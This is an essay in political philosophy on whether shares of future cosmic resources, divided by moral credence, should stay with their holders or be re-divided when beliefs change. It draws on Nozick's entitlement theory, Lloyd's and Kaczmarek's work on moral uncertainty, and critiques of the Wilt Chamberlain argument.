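# Historical entitlement and patterned principles in the division of future resources

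## The problem: a division is agreed, and then beliefs change

Distributive justice is the part of political philosophy that deals with how things like money, land and medical care should be divided. Philosophers disagree about what makes a division just. Some think it depends on history, so that if people came by their possessions honestly, the result is just, however unequal. Others think it depends on whether people's shares match something about them, such as their need, merit or effort.

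The same disagreement arises over resources that nobody has used yet. People with different moral views might one day divide the galaxies within humanity's reach, giving each view a share that matches its support. But moral opinion changes, as it has about slavery and the treatment of animals. Should the shares then change too, or are the holders entitled to keep what the division gave them?

### Holdings and titles

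A *holding* is something that a person or party controls and may use, such as money in a bank account, a field, or in principle a galaxy. The American philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), preferred this word to the usual "distribution". He wrote that "distribution" tends to make people picture somebody giving out a supply of things, and perhaps having to correct mistakes, like an adult who cuts a pie carelessly and then adjusts the children's portions. He thought this picture was false of a free society, where people get what they have from one another, through exchange or as gifts.

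A *title*, which Nozick called an entitlement, is a moral right to a particular holding, one that others must respect. People can have a holding without a title to it, as a thief does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* discusses another example, from Nozick's critic G. A. Cohen. A rolling pin rolls out of one kitchen and downhill into a neighbour's, and the neighbour mistakes it for a pin he lost long ago. He has done nothing wrong, and he controls the pin, but most people would say that it is still not his, because its owner never chose to part with it. Because a title is to a particular thing, a car owner's right to her car does not depend on how many cars other people have.

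### Moral theories and credence

A *moral theory* is a general account of which acts are right and which outcomes are good. Utilitarians hold that people should bring about as much wellbeing as they can. Others hold that some acts, such as breaking a promise, can be wrong even when they would do a little more good. I use *value system* more loosely, for a moral theory or any other settled view of what resources are for.

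*Credence* is degree of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks rain is a little more likely than not might have a credence of 0.6 in rain. People have credences in moral theories too, and a person who is unsure which theory is true is in a state of *moral uncertainty*. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) gives the example of Jane, who intends to give away her fortune. On one theory that attracts her, she should pay for deworming pills for distant children; on another, she should support local soup kitchens. Jane might know exactly what the pills and the soup would achieve and still be unsure which theory is true. A medical trial could help if she doubted whether the pills worked, because that is a question of fact, but no trial will settle the moral question.

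Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant think that Jane should split the money according to her credences. If she has a credence of 0.6 in the theory that favours deworming, she should spend 60% of her fortune on pills and 40% on soup. Each theory then has a *credence-proportional share*. This is a minority position among philosophers, and the most popular rule in the field would rarely produce such a split. Philanthropists have still taken up the idea. Kaczmarek and colleagues point to Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who promised to give away billions of dollars and appear to divide their giving in roughly this way through the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The match is loose because Open Philanthropy divides the money among "worldviews" that mix moral opinions with factual ones.

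### A hundred galaxies

Suppose there are 100 galaxies to divide between two value systems, A and B. Supporters of A might want to fill the galaxies with as many happy people as possible, while supporters of B might want to leave most galaxies as they are. At first, A has 60% of the support and B has 40%, so A gets 60 galaxies and B gets 40. Years later, after new arguments emerge, support for A falls to 30% and support for B rises to 70%. Nobody has stolen or cheated, but the shares no longer match each system's support. Matching them again would require moving 30 galaxies from A to B. Such a move is a *re-division*.

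| | Support for A | Support for B | Galaxies for A | Galaxies for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the division | 60% | 40% | 60 | 40 |
| Later, if the shares stay put | 30% | 70% | 60 | 40 |
| Later, after a re-division | 30% | 70% | 30 | 70 |

"Support" can mean two things here, and the example changes with it.

The change can be in how many people hold each view. In a group of 100 people, say 60 accept A and 40 accept B. They divide 100 galaxies in proportion, and the A party holds its 60 in common, as a church holds its land. Then 30 members of the A party come to accept B. The 30 who remain have two galaxies each, while the 70 who now accept B have 40 between them, a little over half a galaxy each. This result depends heavily on the terms of the agreement. If each person had received one galaxy outright, the 30 converts could have taken theirs with them, and 70 galaxies would now be used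 for B without any re-division. Title and belief conflict when the holding belongs to a party that some of its supporters leave, or when the people who think differently are newcomers who had no part in the original agreement.

Support can also mean one person's confidence. Suppose one decision maker controls all 100 galaxies and has a credence of 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B. She sets aside 60 galaxies to use according to A and 40 to use according to B. Later she changes her credences in light of new evidence or argument, which philosophers call *updating*, and her credence in A falls to 0.3. She has made no promise to anyone, and if she moves 30 galaxies from A to B, no one else loses a holding. She was the only owner of the A share, unless one counts the *representative* that some philosophers include in their models of such decisions, an imagined agent that holds and uses a theory's share.

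The right answer may differ between parties who divide resources by agreement and a single decision maker. When people agree on a division, each side gives up its claim to the rest in return for security in its own share, and its members make plans around that share. Taking 30 galaxies from the remaining members of the A party would mean taking them from people who kept their side of the bargain. The single decision maker has no agreement with anyone else. If her old division binds her, she must keep spending most of her resources on a value system that she now thinks is probably mistaken. A person can have good reasons to stick to a plan, but it is less obvious that she can have obligations to a theory.

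### Two rival answers

One answer is that the holders keep what the division gave them. This view descends from Nozick, who argued in 1974 that whether holdings are just depends on how they came about. He set out principles for acquiring things, transferring them and correcting past injustice. On this view, if the A party acquired its 60 galaxies fairly, it has a title to them and does not lose it when A becomes less popular. Similarly, a family that buys a house does not forfeit it when the neighbours' opinion of the family's religion falls. The numbers 60 and 40 explain how the parties settled on their shares, but they have no bearing on who is entitled to the galaxies afterwards. The holders can still give galaxies away or trade them, but others may not take them because opinion has changed.

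The other answer is that the shares follow the decision maker's present beliefs. It comes from work on moral uncertainty, most of it written between 2016 and 2025. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, sketched some of the ideas in a 2016 blog post, and the philosopher Harry Lloyd turned similar ones into a formal theory in a 2022 working paper, *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*. A received 60 galaxies because the decision maker had a credence of 0.6 in it. Her credence is now 0.3, which supports a share of 30. Lloyd objects to letting the "dead hand" of a person's past credences govern what she does now. His position is striking because he describes each theory's representative as the owner of its share, free to spend it or to trade with other representatives. Ownership in Nozick's sense does not lapse when other people lose confidence in the owner, whereas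 ownership in Lloyd's sense shrinks as the decision maker's confidence falls, so calling the shares "property" does not by itself settle the dispute.

Lloyd wrote about one person's decisions and Nozick about a society of many people, and each answer looks strongest in the setting it was written for. Applying Nozick's view to shares held for theories inside one person's deliberation requires further argument, as does applying Lloyd's to galaxies that belong to somebody else.

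### Why space makes the question sharp

Almost anything worth dividing on Earth already has an owner and a past. Nozick wrote that things come into the world already attached to people who have claims over them, and that philosophers who ask how to share them out treat them as if they had appeared from nowhere. But he conceded that a complete theory of justice might also have to cover things that really did appear from nowhere, and that the usual formulas, "to each according to" need or merit, might be useful there. A distant galaxy comes close to that case, since nobody made it or has worked on it. A follower of Nozick could therefore accept a 60–40 split by support as a reasonable first division and still deny that anyone may revise it afterwards. Whether a person or a state can acquire a title to such things at all is a separate question. The Outer Space Treaty restricts appropriation,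 and Common Wealth's *Star Wars* describes a dispute over whether the treaty's ban covers private owners as well as states.

The quantities are also far outside ordinary experience. *How to make the future better* estimates that the solar system's resources alone could increase available energy roughly a billionfold. *If stars were given out today* uses figures of 100 billion stars in the Milky Way and about 2×10²¹ in the whole region that humanity could affect. If people divided the larger number in proportion to present wealth, each US dollar would correspond to about 4.4 million stars. Under credence-proportional division, even a one-percentage-point drop in the credence for A would move about 2×10¹⁹ stars, as many as there are in 200 million galaxies the size of the Milky Way.

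The first division might also last. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios about artificial intelligence, recommends a course for the coming decades. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, a reply from July 2026, objects to the scenario's epilogue, in which people have permanent, tradable property rights over cosmic resources and some buy up other people's galaxies. Such rights may not hold, though. The essay *On owning galaxies* finds no solid argument that human property would survive the arrival of AI systems far more capable than people.

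If property rights do survive, someone has to enforce them over great distances. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes that every spacecraft sent to settle a star system carry a superintelligent AI guardian, which would protect property rights and prevent a few catastrophic acts. The name alludes to Nozick's "night-watchman state", which does little more than protect its citizens against force, theft and fraud. Legitimate authorities could update the guardians' rules, but Forethought concedes that the scheme is a lock-in event, meaning that a bad early choice could become very hard to undo. The values of the inhabitants of different star systems would diverge over time, so a mismatch between shares and beliefs is close to certain. Distance makes this mismatch hard to correct. A message from Earth takes more than two million years to reach the Andromeda galaxy, so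 an order to hand over territory there would arrive long after the change of opinion that prompted it.

The parties could soften the conflict by dividing less at the start. According to *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, the scenario's supplement suggests dividing 10% of resources now, another 10% in a century, 10% more in a millennium, and so on. Suppose the parties in the example divide only 10 galaxies at first, 6 for A and 4 for B, and opinion shifts before they divide the other 90. A then receives 27 of the 90 and B receives 63. Their totals are 33 and 67, close to the new balance of belief, and nobody has lost a galaxy they already owned. But the 90 galaxies have no owner in the meantime. Forethought warns that where people may keep whatever they can grab and defend, they have a reason to race for it, and may burn up part of the resources to arrive first.

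## Historical, end-state and patterned principles

The case for letting holders keep their galaxies rests on Nozick's *entitlement theory*, which has three principles. The principle of acquisition sets out how a person can come to own something that nobody owned before. The principle of transfer sets out how an owner can pass a holding to someone else, by sale or gift for example, or abandon it. The principle of rectification covers what people should do about holdings that arose through theft, fraud, enslavement or other breaches of the first two principles.

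### How titles arise and pass on

For a world in which nobody ever broke the rules, Nozick could define who has a title to what in three clauses:

1. Whoever takes an unowned thing in a way that the principle of acquisition permits has a title to it.
2. Whoever receives a thing from its rightful owner, in a way that the principle of transfer permits, has a title to it.
3. There are no other titles. Every title comes from clause 1, or from clause 1 followed by any number of uses of clause 2.

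Suppose a woman carves a bowl from driftwood that belongs to nobody. She sells it to a neighbour, who leaves it to his nephew. The nephew has a title through one acquisition and two transfers, even if he neither needs the bowl nor deserves it. Under clause 3, titles arise only through acquisition and transfer, so needing the bowl more or holding sounder moral opinions would not give someone else a title to it. On this theory, a society's distribution is just if all its members have titles to what they hold, which can be established without comparing their shares.

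Nozick likened just transfers to the steps of a valid proof. Valid steps from true premises never lead to a false conclusion, however long the proof, and just transfers from a just situation never lead to an unjust one. The comparison also explains why an early theft matters so much. A series of honest sales that began with a stolen bowl does not give the last buyer title to it, just as a proof with a false premise does not establish its conclusion.

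But Nozick also pointed out where the likeness fails. A statement is true if someone *could* derive it from true premises, even if nobody has, but a holding is not just merely because it could have come about justly. A thief's victims could have given him their money as presents, leaving him with exactly what he has now, but he has no title to the money because they did not give it to him.

Suppose, likewise, that the A party seizes 60 galaxies by force and leaves 40 for the B party, and that B's members would have accepted this split if asked. The numbers are the same as in a fair agreement, but A has no title to its 60 because no agreement took place.

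### Repairing past wrongs

Since people do steal and defraud, the theory needs its principle of rectification. Nozick only sketched how it would work. Someone applying it would need to know what the injustices were and what followed from them, and then estimate what people would have held without the injustices. Where that is uncertain, he suggested using probabilities and expected values. The result is one or more descriptions of how holdings should be, and if the actual holdings match none of them, people must bring one about. The theory therefore uses imaginary histories, but only to measure the repair needed after a real wrong. In a footnote, Nozick allowed that if several descriptions qualify, considerations such as equality might help people choose between them.

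A change of belief is not a wrong of this kind, so when support for A falls, the principle of rectification gives B no claim to more galaxies. B would have a claim if the A party had falsified the count that fixed the shares. If A's true support at the time was 50%, rectification would aim at roughly the 50–50 split that an honest count would have produced, adjusted for what each side would have done with its galaxies since. It would not aim at the 30–70 split that matches today's support, because today's support doesn't affect how much B lost through the fraud.

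### What Nozick left open

Nozick called the content of the principles of acquisition and transfer a "complicated truth" and did not try to state it. He also left questions about rectification unanswered, such as how far back people must go in correcting old injustices, and what they owe when only the descendants of the wrongdoers and victims are alive.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nozick relied on his readers' intuitions to fill the gaps. Most readers would agree that people cannot come to own a thing just by wanting it or concentrating hard on it, and that some physical engagement with it is necessary. Cohen took Nozick's silence to mean that any step free of injustice passes on a title, and he offered the stray rolling pin as a counterexample. The encyclopedia argues that this misreads the theory, since a step can be innocent without conferring a title, but acknowledges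 that the example exposes how little Nozick said about which steps do confer one.

Vallentyne (2011), in *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice*, finds further gaps. People seem to have rights over their own bodies without having acquired them from anyone, so the theory needs a principle about initial rights. It also needs one about what people may do to prevent injustice. Nozick also assumed without argument that every enforceable right is a right of ownership over something.

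Because of these gaps, the theory does not settle whether two parties can create titles to unowned galaxies simply by agreeing on who gets which. It does imply that the A and B parties can trade galaxies if they already own them.

### End-state principles

Nozick contrasted his theory with principles that ignore history. An *end-state principle* judges a distribution only by the amounts that people hold. To compare two distributions, one needs only a table of who has what and a rule for ranking such tables. It follows that if two people swap their entire holdings, say ten units for five, the new distribution is exactly as just as the old one. Nozick first defined these principles for a single moment, then widened the definition to cover a series of moments. A rule that gives people more now because they had less last year is still an end-state principle, since it considers only the amounts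 people held at each moment.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with three possible distributions of income among three people, here called Ann, Ben and Cal.

| | Ann | Ben | Cal | Total | Lowest income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution 1 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 31 | 9 |
| Distribution 2 | 4 | 22 | 13 | 39 | 4 |
| Distribution 3 | 20 | 8 | 8 | 36 | 8 |

Someone who wants the largest total will choose Distribution 2, while someone who wants incomes to be as equal as possible will choose Distribution 1. A follower of John Rawls will also choose Distribution 1, because Rawls's "difference principle" favours the distribution in which the worst-off person has the most.

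The encyclopedia then adds facts that nobody could work out from the table. In Distribution 2, Ann is Ben's slave, and Ben pays Cal to oversee her. In Distribution 1, Ben and Cal have partly freed her, but they still exploit her like a slave for one week a month. She is entirely free only in Distribution 3, which none of the three principles selects. Most people would want to know these facts before deciding which distribution is just.

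A utilitarian could reply that the table should measure wellbeing, in which case Ann's misery as a slave would lower her score. This reply has some force, but the difficulty remains, because a score of 4 could mean either that Ann is a slave or that she has a painful illness that nobody caused. On an end-state principle, the two cases are equally just if the other scores are the same.

Nozick thought that people on the left should share this objection. He imagined a socialist who believes that workers have earned the full product of their labour. This socialist would still object to the present distribution if it had the same shape as the ideal one but gave the owners of capital what the workers should get, and the workers what the owners should get. Nozick agreed that it matters who earned what, but thought the socialist was mistaken about which kinds of work create titles to which things.

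Dividing galaxies by credence is not an end-state principle, because it depends on who gets which share. In the example of the 100 galaxies, the principle at first requires 60 for A and 40 for B and rules out the reverse, even though both divisions contain the same amounts.

### Patterned principles

Applying a *patterned principle* requires knowing something about the holders as well as the amounts. Nozick called a principle patterned if it makes shares vary with some "natural dimension" such as merit or need, with a weighted sum of such dimensions, or with several dimensions in order of priority. A hospital that treats the sickest patients first, and uses waiting time only to break ties, ranks its dimensions in this way.

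His main example was distribution by moral merit, under which nobody may have a larger share than someone of greater merit. This principle doesn't specify how much more the better person should have, because it assumes only that people can rank one another's merit. If they could measure merit on a scale, a stricter principle would be possible. Credence is a number, so a principle based on it can determine every share exactly.

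Distribution by merit is also a historical principle, because people's merit depends on what they have done. Nozick contrasted it with "Distribute according to I.Q.", which is patterned but not historical. Applying the I.Q. principle requires everyone's test scores, but no information about what they did in the past. The past causes of a person's I.Q., such as schooling and nutrition, make no difference to their share once the score is known.

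The entitlement theory is historical but not patterned. In a society that follows it, some people earn wages, others win at gambling, and others live on interest or on gifts from admirers. No single dimension explains who ends up with what. Partial patterns will appear because people often pay those who benefit them, and the economist Friedrich Hayek suggested that a free society rewards people in line with the benefits others think they provide. Nozick replied that this is only one partial pattern, since people also inherit money and give it away for reasons of their own. He thought the resulting distribution would still be intelligible, because each transfer makes sense to the person who makes it, even if the whole has no design.

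Merit and entitlement both depend on the past. Under a merit principle, a person's history determines the size of her share, and any goods of the right value will do, whereas under the entitlement theory it determines which particular things are hers. A woman who has behaved admirably might deserve a car's worth of goods, but only the person who bought this car from its owner has a title to it.

Nozick later used "patterned" more broadly, to include end-state principles. The narrower meaning is more useful for discussing credence, because the question there is which facts about a theory or its supporters should determine a share.

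### Where credence-proportional division belongs

Kaczmarek and colleagues define credence-proportional division without mentioning time. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out on distributive justice, anyone who proposes a pattern also has to specify *when* it must hold. That choice affects what kind of principle credence-proportional division is.

If shares must always match present credence, the principle is patterned and unhistorical, like distribution by I.Q. Suppose two donors each have a credence of 0.3 in A today, but one has always had it and the other had a credence of 0.6 until last week. Under this principle, they should divide their money in the same way, because their past credences make no difference.

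Lloyd accepts this consequence, although his theory involves many contracts and owners. He holds that a decision maker should now do whatever would be appropriate if she had always had her present credences and evidence. To work this out, she imagines the bargains that the theories' representatives would have struck in all her past decisions, given what she believes today. These bargains resemble a history, but a hypothetical one, like the presents that the thief's victims never gave him. Actual events count for little. Suppose that the imagined bargain gives one theory control of this year's budget and the other control of next year's, but the decision maker ignores it and spends this year's money as she likes. On Lloyd's view, she should still spend next year's money as the bargain specifies. Under the entitlement theory, by contrast, a party that had paid for something and not received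 it would have a claim to redress.

Kaczmarek and colleagues write that each representative is "initially entitled" to a proportional share, where "initially" means before the representatives start to bargain over the decision at hand. This entitlement does not carry over to the next decision, which calls for a new model with shares based on the decision maker's credences at that time. The pattern also governs only the starting shares, so if the representatives agree to spend everything on a charity that each regards as second best, the final spending need not match the credences.

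Under what philosophers call a *starting-gate* principle, the pattern has to hold only once. The parties divide the galaxies according to credence on a particular day, and from then on they may keep, trade or give away what they have. The principle is therefore patterned for the first division and historical afterwards. If A starts with 60 galaxies and B with 40, and A later sells 10 to B, the 50–50 result is just because the sale was just. If A instead keeps all 60, its holding remains just even if support for A falls to 30%.

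| Principle | What one must know to apply it | Historical? | Patterned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal incomes | The amounts people hold | No | Only in Nozick's wider sense |
| Reward by moral merit | Everyone's merit, given what they have done | Yes | Yes |
| "Distribute according to I.Q." | Everyone's present score | No | Yes |
| Entitlement theory | How each holding came about | Yes | No |
| Shares always match present credence | Credences now | No | Yes |
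| Shares match credence once, then free trade | Credences on the day of the division, and every transfer since | Yes, after the start | Only at the start |

Nozick's remarks on love suggest how a share could outlast the credence that justified it. A man may fall in love with a woman because of her wit, but he loves her and not her wit, and he does not transfer his love to the next person who is wittier. His love can also survive the loss of her wit. In a one-off division, credence might similarly be the reason A received 60 galaxies without being a condition of keeping them. The comparison shows only that such an arrangement makes sense. Nozick found it puzzling that love works this way, and he did not use it to prove anything about property.

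The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* report the philosopher Hillel Steiner's point that Nozick's arguments against patterns work only against applying them continually. They do not count against using a pattern once, to assign portions of nature to their first owners, so Nozick has less reason to object to a starting-gate principle. Vallentyne goes further and calls Nozick's distinctions "somewhat confused and not very useful". In his view, Nozick's real target is any theory that is not *purely procedural*. On a purely procedural theory, a distribution is just if people reached it by just steps from a just situation, and almost any principle can supply the starting point. This test bears more directly on the dispute over the galaxies. A's 60 galaxies can become unjust without anyone having taken an unjust step if shares must always match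 present credence, but not if credence matters only at the start. Nozick's own terms are still useful for identifying the information that a principle requires, which reveals the likeness between credence and I.Q.

A starting-gate principle faces a further difficulty with later generations. Vallentyne notes that if people may leave their property to whomever they like, their children will not begin from the equal positions an egalitarian wanted. A similar problem arises with belief. The grandchildren of A's supporters may inherit A's galaxies through a party whose views they reject, while the grandchildren of people who had no share may believe in B and have nothing to use for it. People could divide the resources again for each generation, but the more often they do so, the closer they come to making shares follow present credence.

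### Is credence a "natural dimension"?

Nozick's definition of a patterned principle covers only natural dimensions, and he admitted that he had no general test for which dimensions are natural. He included the word "natural" because otherwise every distribution would be patterned. For any list of holdings, one could give each person a score equal to what he or she already has, and shares would then vary with the score.

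Credence may not qualify, because merit, need and I.Q. are features of the people who receive the shares, while the decision maker's credence in A is a fact about the decision maker. Two people can read the same book about A and form credences of 0.6 and 0.1. The first would then give A a share six times larger than the second would, although A is the same theory.

However, Nozick's own examples include dimensions of this kind. He listed "usefulness to society" as a possible basis for a patterned principle, and how useful a person is depends on what other people need. He also regarded Hayek's proposal as patterned, and it concerns the benefits that others *perceive*, which depend on their states of mind. Credence is also not an artificial score, because a decision maker can write down her credences before she divides anything, and her actual division may then fail to match them. It would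 be artificial only if someone inferred a donor's credences from her grants, since the two would then match whatever she did. Credence therefore seems natural enough for Nozick's purpose. Support is more clearly natural when it means the number of people in a party, because a party's size is a feature of the party.

Because the belief is someone else's, A's share can halve when the decision maker loses confidence in A, even if A's supporters have done nothing differently. Under a merit principle, by contrast, a worker can raise her share by behaving better. Markets also expose people to changes of opinion. A singer who goes out of fashion will sell fewer tickets next year, but her former fans cannot reclaim what they paid her last year. Under a rule that follows present credence, a loss of confidence reduces even what A already holds.

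### A compulsory principle of transfer

A defender of re-division might try to make it part of the entitlement theory. The theory allows any holding that results from just transfers, so perhaps the rules of just transfer could require holders to hand over part of their share when credence in their theory falls.

Nozick anticipated this move in a footnote. He imagined a "gimmicky" principle of transfer under which anyone with more than the average income must give the excess to people below the average, to bring them up to it. If three people have 10, 20 and 60, the average is 30. The richest must give 20 to the poorest and 10 to the other, so all three end up with 30. The rule has the form of a principle of transfer, but it always produces equality. Nozick replied that one could define "principle of transfer" to exclude compulsory transfers, or say that no correct principle of transfer in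 a free society would be like this. He thought both replies were sound and the first probably better, but he did not supply the definition.

The rule "Hand over your share when credence falls" has the same structure. When support for A drops to 30%, A must give up exactly 30 galaxies, because it holds 30 more than the pattern assigns it. The holder's choice plays no part. As a general rule of transfer, then, it is a gimmick in Nozick's sense.

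A cleverer version makes the title itself conditional. Vallentyne imagines a society in which people can own things only on condition that they hold no more than 150% of the average person's share of resources, with any excess belonging to the king. A million people each freely give 25 cents to Wilt Chamberlain, the basketball player in Nozick's best-known example. Every gift is valid, but the donors can pass on only the conditional rights they had. If the gifts take Chamberlain over the limit, the king owns the excess, although nobody has forced Chamberlain to transfer anything he owned. Similarly, A might receive its galaxies on condition that it never holds more than its current share of support. Excluding compulsory transfers would not help Nozick here, because A's title to the 30 galaxies would end without one.

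He also could not object to every condition of this sort, because he attached one himself, the Lockean proviso, which Vallentyne reads as limiting what owners may do for as long as they own a thing. But the proviso is meant to keep other people from becoming worse off than a stated baseline, whereas a fall in A's support need not harm anybody. If a theorist attached the credence condition to every title, regardless of what the holders had agreed, that would move the same gimmick from the principle of transfer to the principle of acquisition.

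The condition is much less suspect if the parties choose it. Nozick accepted that people can divide the right to control a thing over time, with one person deciding this year and another the next. A and B could agree at the outset to count their supporters every century and transfer galaxies accordingly. When A then handed over 30 galaxies, it would be keeping its word, and B's title to them would come from the agreement.

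## The Wilt Chamberlain argument, premise by premise

Most patterned principles apply whether or not anyone has agreed to them, and Nozick thought this creates a problem as soon as people start to use their shares. He illustrated this with a story about basketball, now the best-known example in his book.

### A million quarters

Nozick lets his readers start from whatever distribution they think is just, such as equal shares or shares that vary with need or effort. He calls it D1 and supposes it is in place. Wilt Chamberlain, one of the great basketball players of the time, then signs a one-year contract that gives him 25 cents from the price of every ticket to a home game. The fans cheerfully drop their quarters into a special box with his name on it, because seeing him play is worth the full price to them. A million people attend during the season, so Chamberlain receives $250,000, which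 is far above the average income and more than anyone else has. Nozick calls the new distribution D2.

Nozick argued that D2 is just. The fans could have spent their quarters on candy bars or on copies of the left-wing magazine *Dissent*, but they chose to watch Chamberlain. The people who stayed at home still have everything they had under D1. Nobody had a claim to anyone else's holdings before the season began, and Nozick asked how an exchange between two people could give a third person a claim to part of what changed hands.

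Nozick also set the story in a socialist society, so that readers could not blame the result on capitalism. Chamberlain meets his work quota there and plays basketball after hours. In a second example, a man melts down some of his own possessions, builds a machine from the metal, and gives a weekly philosophy lecture to anyone who will turn the handle. Other people give him raw materials in return for lectures, and he trades what the machine produces. He now has a small private factory, although everyone used only what the socialist distribution had given them. Nozick wrote that the society "would have to forbid capitalist acts between consenting adults" to prevent this.

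Philosophers still disagree about whether the example proves anything. Aeon Skoble wrote in *Rights, Restrictions, and Reality*, for the fiftieth anniversary of Nozick's book in 2024, that they were divided over Nozick's ideas, though he thought they took classical liberals a little more seriously than before. Eric Mack, a libertarian philosopher who has defended the example at length, recalls that academics thought the book brilliant but profoundly mistaken.

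### Three arguments in one example

People often treat the story as a single argument, but it contains three, and an objection to one of them may leave the others standing. One argument is about just steps:

1. D1 is just.
2. People move from D1 to D2 by just steps alone.
3. Any distribution that people reach from a just one by just steps alone is also just.

It follows that D2 is just, even though it breaks the pattern. Since D1 could have followed any pattern the reader favoured, a distribution can be just without matching that pattern.

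Another argument is about what a title includes:

4. Under D1, each fan has a title to her money.
5. A title to money includes the right to give it away or exchange it.
6. To take the money from Chamberlain because it upsets the pattern is to defeat the right that the fan exercised when she paid him.

It follows that nobody can consistently give people titles under D1 and then reverse what they do with them.

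The remaining argument is about what it takes to keep a pattern in place:

7. People who are free to use their shares will upset the pattern.
8. To keep the pattern, someone must repeatedly stop people's transfers or take back what others have received.
9. It is wrong to interfere with people's lives in this way.

Keeping a pattern in place is therefore wrong. Nozick argued for premises 7 and 8 and left his readers to supply premise 9.

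The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the arguments about just steps and titles as internal criticisms, which use only what a defender of the pattern has already accepted. The defender said that D1 was just, so she owes an explanation of how injustice got into D2. She can't reply that D2 must be unjust because it fails her principle, since that principle is in dispute. The argument about interference is weaker if it assumes that liberty matters more than equality, because many defenders of patterns would deny that. According to the encyclopedia, Nozick did not intend this reading, but his own wording encouraged it.

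### Did the fans own their quarters outright?

Many critics, including Thomas Nagel, Thomas Scanlon and Cheyney Ryan in the 1970s, have attacked premise 5, that a title to money includes the right to give it away. Nozick lets readers choose how much each person gets in D1, but he assumes that each person has full private ownership of their share, with no limits on how much one person may collect from others. Someone who cares about equality would probably not have chosen a D1 with those rights.

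People often have a title to something without being free to pass it on. A lecturer can keep her colleagues out of the office her university gives her, but she can't sell it or leave it to her son. Money can come with limits too. Suppose that D1 includes a 70% tax on unusually large earnings and that everyone knows this when the season starts. The state collects $175,000 of the fans' quarters, and Chamberlain keeps $75,000. He has no complaint, because he never had a title to the rest, and neither do the fans, because they were never free to give him a quarter untaxed. The story then gives no reason to think the tax is unjust.

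John Quiggin makes a related point in *Locke + Nozick = Locke* (Crooked Timber, 2016). He reads the example as a case of gains from trade, which people can make under any initial allocation of rights. If so, the benefit to Chamberlain and his fans does not show which initial allocation is right.

Nagel made a deeper criticism in his 1975 review, "Libertarianism without Foundations". According to Mises Daily, he denies that people have property rights independent of society, and he accused Nozick of arbitrarily postulating them. The publisher still asked him to write the foreword to a later edition of Nozick's book, as Natural Rights Libertarian's *ASU Turns Forty, and Thomas Nagel Recants…Sort Of* reports with some surprise.

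A few pages after the Chamberlain story, Nozick replies that patterned principles do not simply distribute better what entitlement principles give people, because they omit the right to choose what to do with one's share. People may spend their shares on themselves, but if several each spend a little on the same friend, the friend ends up with more than the pattern allows. Nozick calls this "individualism with a vengeance". Families are a particular problem, because parents give things to their children all the time. A defender of the pattern must either treat the whole family as one holder, which needs a justification, or forbid ordinary acts of love. Nozick thinks that such theories concentrate on who should receive things and leave out people's interest in giving.

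This shows that limited titles have a drawback, but how serious it is depends on the pattern. Strict equality would rule out a generous birthday present, while a tax on earnings above $100,000 would still allow one.

Hillel Steiner put the objection more sharply, in a remark the encyclopedia quotes: patterned theories "create rights to interfere with the rights that they have created". That would be a contradiction if the original rights had no limits, but Nozick accepted that property rights have limits. He wrote that owning a knife let him leave it where he liked, though not in someone else's chest. The law against stabbing doesn't interfere with his title to the knife, since the title never included stabbing people. Nagel, Scanlon and Ryan can say the same about the tax. Nozick would answer that only other people's rights can limit a title, and that other people have no right to Chamberlain's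 earnings. But the two sides disagree about whether other people have such a right, so Nozick needs an argument from outside the example.

He offered one, arguing that taking the earnings of several hours' work is like taking those hours and making the person work for someone else's purposes. He compared a man who must work extra hours to buy film tickets with a man who is happy to look at sunsets. If the state may not force the second man to give up his leisure for the needy, why may it take the first man's extra wages? On this view, a patterned principle makes other people part-owners of the worker. The encyclopedia treats this as a separate and more external argument. It depends on Chamberlain having earned the money by working, so it would do little to protect a party's claim to a galaxy that it received in a division and has never touched.

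### People who were not at the game

One can accept that the fans owned their money and still question whether their payments were harmless. In *Robert Nozick and Wilt Chamberlain*, Cohen (1995) set out to refute what he took to be Nozick's main argument against socialism. His subtitle, "how patterns preserve liberty", reverses Nozick's section title, "How Liberty Upsets Patterns". Cohen objected that transfers also affect third parties, including people not yet born. Those who stayed at home still have their money, but they now live alongside someone much richer.

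Suppose everyone in a town has $10,000 and the only house by the lake comes up for sale. Under D1, any resident might get it. After the season, Chamberlain can outbid them all, and if he also buys the land around the house, he can decide who builds there. A woman who never went to a game still has her $10,000, but it no longer gives her the same chance of living by the lake. Her children will grow up in a town where one family owns the shore, and they could not agree or object to this because they did not yet exist.

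Jacobin's *How Capitalism Undermines Freedom* (2024), another assessment written fifty years after Nozick's book, sides with Cohen. It rejects the idea that people must accept an unequal society to preserve liberty. If great wealth gives some people power over others, a pattern that limits wealth might protect more freedom than it takes away.

Nozick anticipated part of this objection. In a footnote, he granted that a transfer can change what a third party is able to do, and asked what we should say if the people who made the transfer had instead used their own holdings to the same effect. If the fans had pooled their quarters and bought the lake house themselves, the woman would still have lost her chance of living there, but most people would think she had no claim of justice against them. He also considered that Chamberlain's wealth might make her envious, but said he could not understand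 how envy could ground such a claim.

The footnote gives a good answer to a complaint about a single house. It is less convincing against Cohen's worry about power, because a million fans would struggle to act together, while Chamberlain can decide alone. It also helps little with future generations. Nozick asked how a third party *who had no claim before the transfer* could acquire one as a result. People born later had no claim before the transfer, but only because they did not yet exist, and a theory of justice needs some account of what they may expect once they are born.

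Some critics think that third parties had a claim all along. Chamberlain travels to games on public roads, for example, so perhaps he owes society part of what he earns. *What Does Wilt Chamberlain Owe to Society?* (2026) replies that this idea runs into difficult economic and philosophical puzzles. One is that the fans use the same roads, and so does a player whom nobody pays to watch, so road use alone cannot explain why Chamberlain should owe more than they do. The article also rejects the Rawlsian complaint that free markets let morally arbitrary factors, such as inborn talent, influence people's incomes.

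Cohen also used his example of the stray rolling pin against premise 3, that just steps lead only to just results. According to the encyclopedia, however, an innocent step is not always a just transfer, because a just transfer seems to require informed and voluntary dealings between the two people.

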